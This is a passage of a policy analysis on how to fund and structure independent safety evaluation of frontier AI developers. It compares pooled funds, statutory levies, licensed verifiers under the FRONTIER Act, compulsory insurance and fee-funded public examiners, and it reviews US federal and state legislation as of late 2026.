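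None of these findings is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI did shelve a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but because of its own internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

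## Ways to make companies pay without letting them choose the overseer

Several proposals would treat AI developers much as cities treat restaurants. A restaurant's licence fee helps pay for the health inspector, but the restaurant can't pick the inspector, hold back the report or stop the city from closing the kitchen. These proposals rest on the view that the conflict of interest comes much more from who chooses and controls the examiner than from who pays.

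In the Gujarat experiment, some audit firms reported more pollution when a central fund paid them and researchers chose which plants they audited. But METR and Redwood changed the tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, although OpenAI wasn't paying them. Stopping a developer from paying its examiner directly therefore removes only some of the developer's influence. The main designs also differ in who chooses the examiner, who sees the report and who can act on it.

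| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who sees the full report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules | The developer |
| Levy with assigned evaluators | Developers, by law | A public agency or independent board | The agency and the developer | The agency |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the regulator | The regulator, within limits |
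| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Public examiners | Developers, through fees | The government | The government | The government, if the law lets it |

### A pooled fund

Tech Policy Press published a plan for a pooled fund in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set the qualifications for assessors, choose them, pay them and rotate them after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

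If five developers paid $30 million a year each, the fund would have $150 million, three-quarters of what Anthropic alone has promised Accenture. Basing the bill on capital spending would be awkward, though, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so Amazon and Google buy many of the chips it uses. Unless the rules counted rent, a leading developer could owe very little.

The plan cites a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into today's TÜV inspection bodies. The owners had a strong reason to join because a faulty boiler would wreck their own premises, but an AI developer may be much less exposed to the harm its model does.

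In a concentrated market, a voluntary fund is easy to start because only a few companies have to agree, and each would notice if another didn't pay. But if one of five equal contributors leaves after a bad report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, so its managers could feel the same pressure as an auditor with few clients. Having companies pay several years in advance would help, because a company that left early would forfeit money it had already paid.

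The fund also can't force a developer to give evaluators access. It could assign METR to a company that then refused to show METR anything, and it couldn't delay the release of a model that failed its evaluation. A law could grant both powers.

### A levy with assigned evaluators

Under a levy, developers must pay at a rate set by law, and an agency collects the money. A board that the developers don't control keeps a list of qualified evaluators and assigns one to each developer, at random if there are enough evaluators. The evaluator sends its findings to the agency and the developer at the same time, and the agency can order a correction.

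Suppose the aim is to raise $200 million a year, the yearly value of the Accenture contract, from companies with combined revenue of $100 billion.

$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.002

The rate is 0.2 per cent, so a company with sales of $20 billion would pay $40 million. Anthropic and OpenAI alone could cover the whole amount. At their reported third-quarter revenues, their combined annual sales would be about $108 billion, and they would owe about $216 million. Anthropic would owe about $136 million of that, which is less than it has promised to pay an evaluator it chose.

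The rate depends on where the revenue goes. The figures below are invented, and the levy raises $200 million in every row.

| Where the revenue goes | Revenue the levy covers | Companies that pay | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large developers earn $20 billion each | $100 billion | 5 | 0.2 per cent |
| $40 billion moves to 100 small developers with $400 million each, and all pay | $100 billion | 105 | 0.2 per cent |
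| The same, but companies below $500 million are exempt | $60 billion | 5 | 0.33 per cent |
| Free open-weight models replace $50 billion of sales, and companies that host them are exempt | $50 billion | 5 | 0.4 per cent |
| The same, but hosts earn $10 billion and pay the levy | $60 billion | 5 and the hosts | 0.33 per cent |

Even the highest rate is small, so the levy would still be affordable in a dispersed market, but the money could run out sooner. If a basic examination costs $2 million, examining five developers costs $10 million and leaves $190 million for harder work. Examining 105 developers costs $210 million, more than the levy raises.

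A developer that gives away an open-weight model owes little or nothing, so its closed competitors would pay for testing that model, and they would probably object. Basing the levy on the computing power used for training would make the open developer contribute, but it would also tax companies before they had earned anything. An agency could also bill companies that host the model, including a domestic host when the developer is abroad.

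A law that based payments on revenue would also have to define revenue. Otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI, which count cloud sales differently, could owe different amounts on identical business.

Companies could not opt out of a levy, but they could lobby to reduce it. Halving the rate would save each of the five large developers in the first row $20 million a year, so each could spend several million dollars on lobbying and still save money. A developer with revenue of $400 million would save only $400,000 and might reasonably leave the lobbying to others. Market concentration makes the levy cheap to collect, but also gives each payer a good reason to fight it.

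### Licensed verifiers chosen by the developer

American lawmakers have shown more interest in licensing private examiners and letting developers hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Supporters think private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster.

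The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion earned and $10 billion spent.

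Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and talk to staff. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Breaking these rules could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

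A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could still pass that audit. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The developer could still choose a sympathetic IVO, but it couldn't withhold an unfavourable report from the department.

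The bill also requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if the models the IVO verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage them to list every danger they can imagine, so that one of their warnings covers any later accident.

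Policy Gradients welcomes the bill because it leaves technical standards to specialists instead of fixing them in law. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of legislation, likes the combination of competing verifiers and revocable licences. But AI Frontiers objects that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. A ban on result-based fees doesn't stop a developer from rehiring a lenient verifier the next year.

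Concentration among the IVOs would weaken the threat of revocation, since the department may hesitate to revoke a licence if only three IVOs hold one. Judging by the emissions tests, having more developers to serve wouldn't necessarily make IVOs stricter.

Lawmakers could keep most of this system but change who chooses each developer's IVO. The bill already requires large developers to register and pay a fee, though the fee is meant to cover only the cost of registration. If Congress raised the fee and let the department assign and pay the IVOs, the result would be close to the levy described above.

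### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes instead requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The developer pays a premium, and the insurer examines the developer or hires someone to do it. The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has reason to want a strict examination. It can raise the premium or refuse cover, and a developer without cover couldn't operate legally.

Insurance works best when an insurer has many clients whose accidents are unrelated. Five developers with similar models could all file claims at once because of one shared flaw. Many small developers wouldn't be much safer to insure if they had all adapted the same open-weight model. Tech Policy Press also warns that AI risks may be too systemic and global to insure as easily as car accidents, and that insurance would depend on strong liability laws.

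The insurer also pays only up to the limit of the policy. If the law requires $5 billion of cover, an accident that does $500 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $5 billion. Insurers would therefore have more reason to examine the risk of ordinary accidents carefully than the risk of catastrophes.

### Public examiners paid for by fees

The government could also examine developers itself and bill them for the work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the small number of developers makes this practical. Governments accredit private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as the United States does for cloud computing services. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could examine them directly.

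Khan thinks this could be quicker than building a private assessment industry from nothing and might be harder to capture, because the developer wouldn't be paying its own assessor. It would also keep the work close to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

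A public examiner still needs the power to act. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a rule weakens as the examiner gets busier.

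Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with Representative Mike Lawler, is stricter but has a similar exception. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government ran out of time.

Under such a deadline, the number of developers greatly affects how many models go unreviewed. Suppose the agency has three teams and each review takes a team 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams can finish all five reviews within the extended 60 days. If 50 do, the teams can finish only six, and the other 44 models are released without review.

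Fees could pay for more teams. Khan estimates that an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for the centre, which a 0.1 per cent fee on $100 billion of revenue would cover. At that level of funding, Khan expects the main constraint to be the pay of scarce experts and the cost of secure computing environments, as running the tests is comparatively cheap.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would create a new authority funded by charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The authority would oversee compliance, manage federal testing and approve companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger companies would need approval from Congress, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

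The proposal would also reduce concentration, because no company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The authority might then face weaker opponents but have more companies to examine. The proposal is only a framework so far and doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many companies would pay or how much.

Public examiners also have conflicts of interest. A credible agency has to hire people who have worked for developers and may want to do so again, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between jobs. Khan also worries that if an agency relies on measurements that developers supply and methods it designed with them, its reports may present the industry's judgement with the government's authority. An agency that can change its own standards is also constantly open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology.

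The Commerce Department, which would license the IVOs, already faces questions about its dealings with a dominant company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said it had followed proper procedure, and a transfer isn't proof of favouritism. But the episode shows why a public body also needs an outside check, such as published reports or private evaluators who can repeat its tests.

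Fees protect an agency from budget cuts by the legislature, but they make it depend on the industry's income. If one of five equal payers collapses, the agency loses a fifth of its money, perhaps just when it needs to investigate the collapse. To guard against this, the agency could keep a reserve and the government could cover any shortfall.

### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

No federal law yet requires any of this. The White House accord is voluntary, and its signatories have promised to hire their own auditors. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government early access to models, but states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

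The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would reportedly add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The original would override new state auditing duties more broadly, according to BillTrack50. Khan warned about OpenAI's similar proposal that if Congress cancels state rules before the federal system has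 methods and examiners, developers may face neither state rules nor working federal oversight.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help a stricter bill pass, but the president can veto it. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Illinois and Connecticut have gone further. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot. Certification by one of them would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it.

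California has passed two laws on auditors. AI Frontiers reported that one of them, SB 813, had failed, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026. The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption before passing the bill.

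The law that remains sets up a state process for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they may pay one at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If a developer that hired one is later sued over harm from its AI, the audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That benefit is vague, so the law gives developers only a weak reason to buy an audit.

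The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not check their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past year. These rules could cause problems for a firm with ties like Accenture's to Anthropic, but only if it were auditing compliance with state law, which might not include red-teaming a model under a private contract.

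Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under California's two laws, a developer can still choose and pay whoever evaluates it. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's rules would clash with national and international standards still under development, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

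Newsom may want to go further. Nine days after signing the laws, he ordered officials to speed up their implementation and to advise him by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier developers.

In June, Anthropic published its own proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough funding and access. The government could block dangerous models and impose fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic therefore supports making compulsory some of what it has done voluntarily. It also supports giving the government the power to block releases, which Anthropic hasn't given any evaluator.

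### Developers below the thresholds

Each of these designs needs a rule for which companies it covers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the FRONTIER Act to large research budgets lets smaller companies focus on building products. This also keeps the number of examinations manageable. But a threshold based on money can miss a dangerous model that earns no revenue.

Suppose an open-weight developer spends $12 billion over three years but earns only $2 billion, because most people use its models for free. The FRONTIER Act would class it as large but not very large, because a very large developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. It would hire an annual auditor to check whether it followed its own framework, but no licensed IVO would judge whether the framework was any good. Meta would meet the revenue threshold, because the bill counts a company's total revenue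 and Meta's advertising business earns far more than the required $5 billion.

Anthropic's proposal would cover the same open-weight developer. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

The bill partly covers open weights. Any developer above the computing threshold, however little it earns, would have to publish a report on a new model before or at release. The report would include the results of the developer's risk assessments, but the developer would write it itself. The bill also lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

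Thresholds can also become outdated. If training gets more efficient, a company may build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and a smaller budget, and so fall below the thresholds. The bill lets an official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a company.

Even with a perfect threshold, an examiner with power over open models would need to use that power before release, since nobody can recall published weights. Khan points out that incident-reporting rules would also miss open models, because their developers can't observe the incidents.
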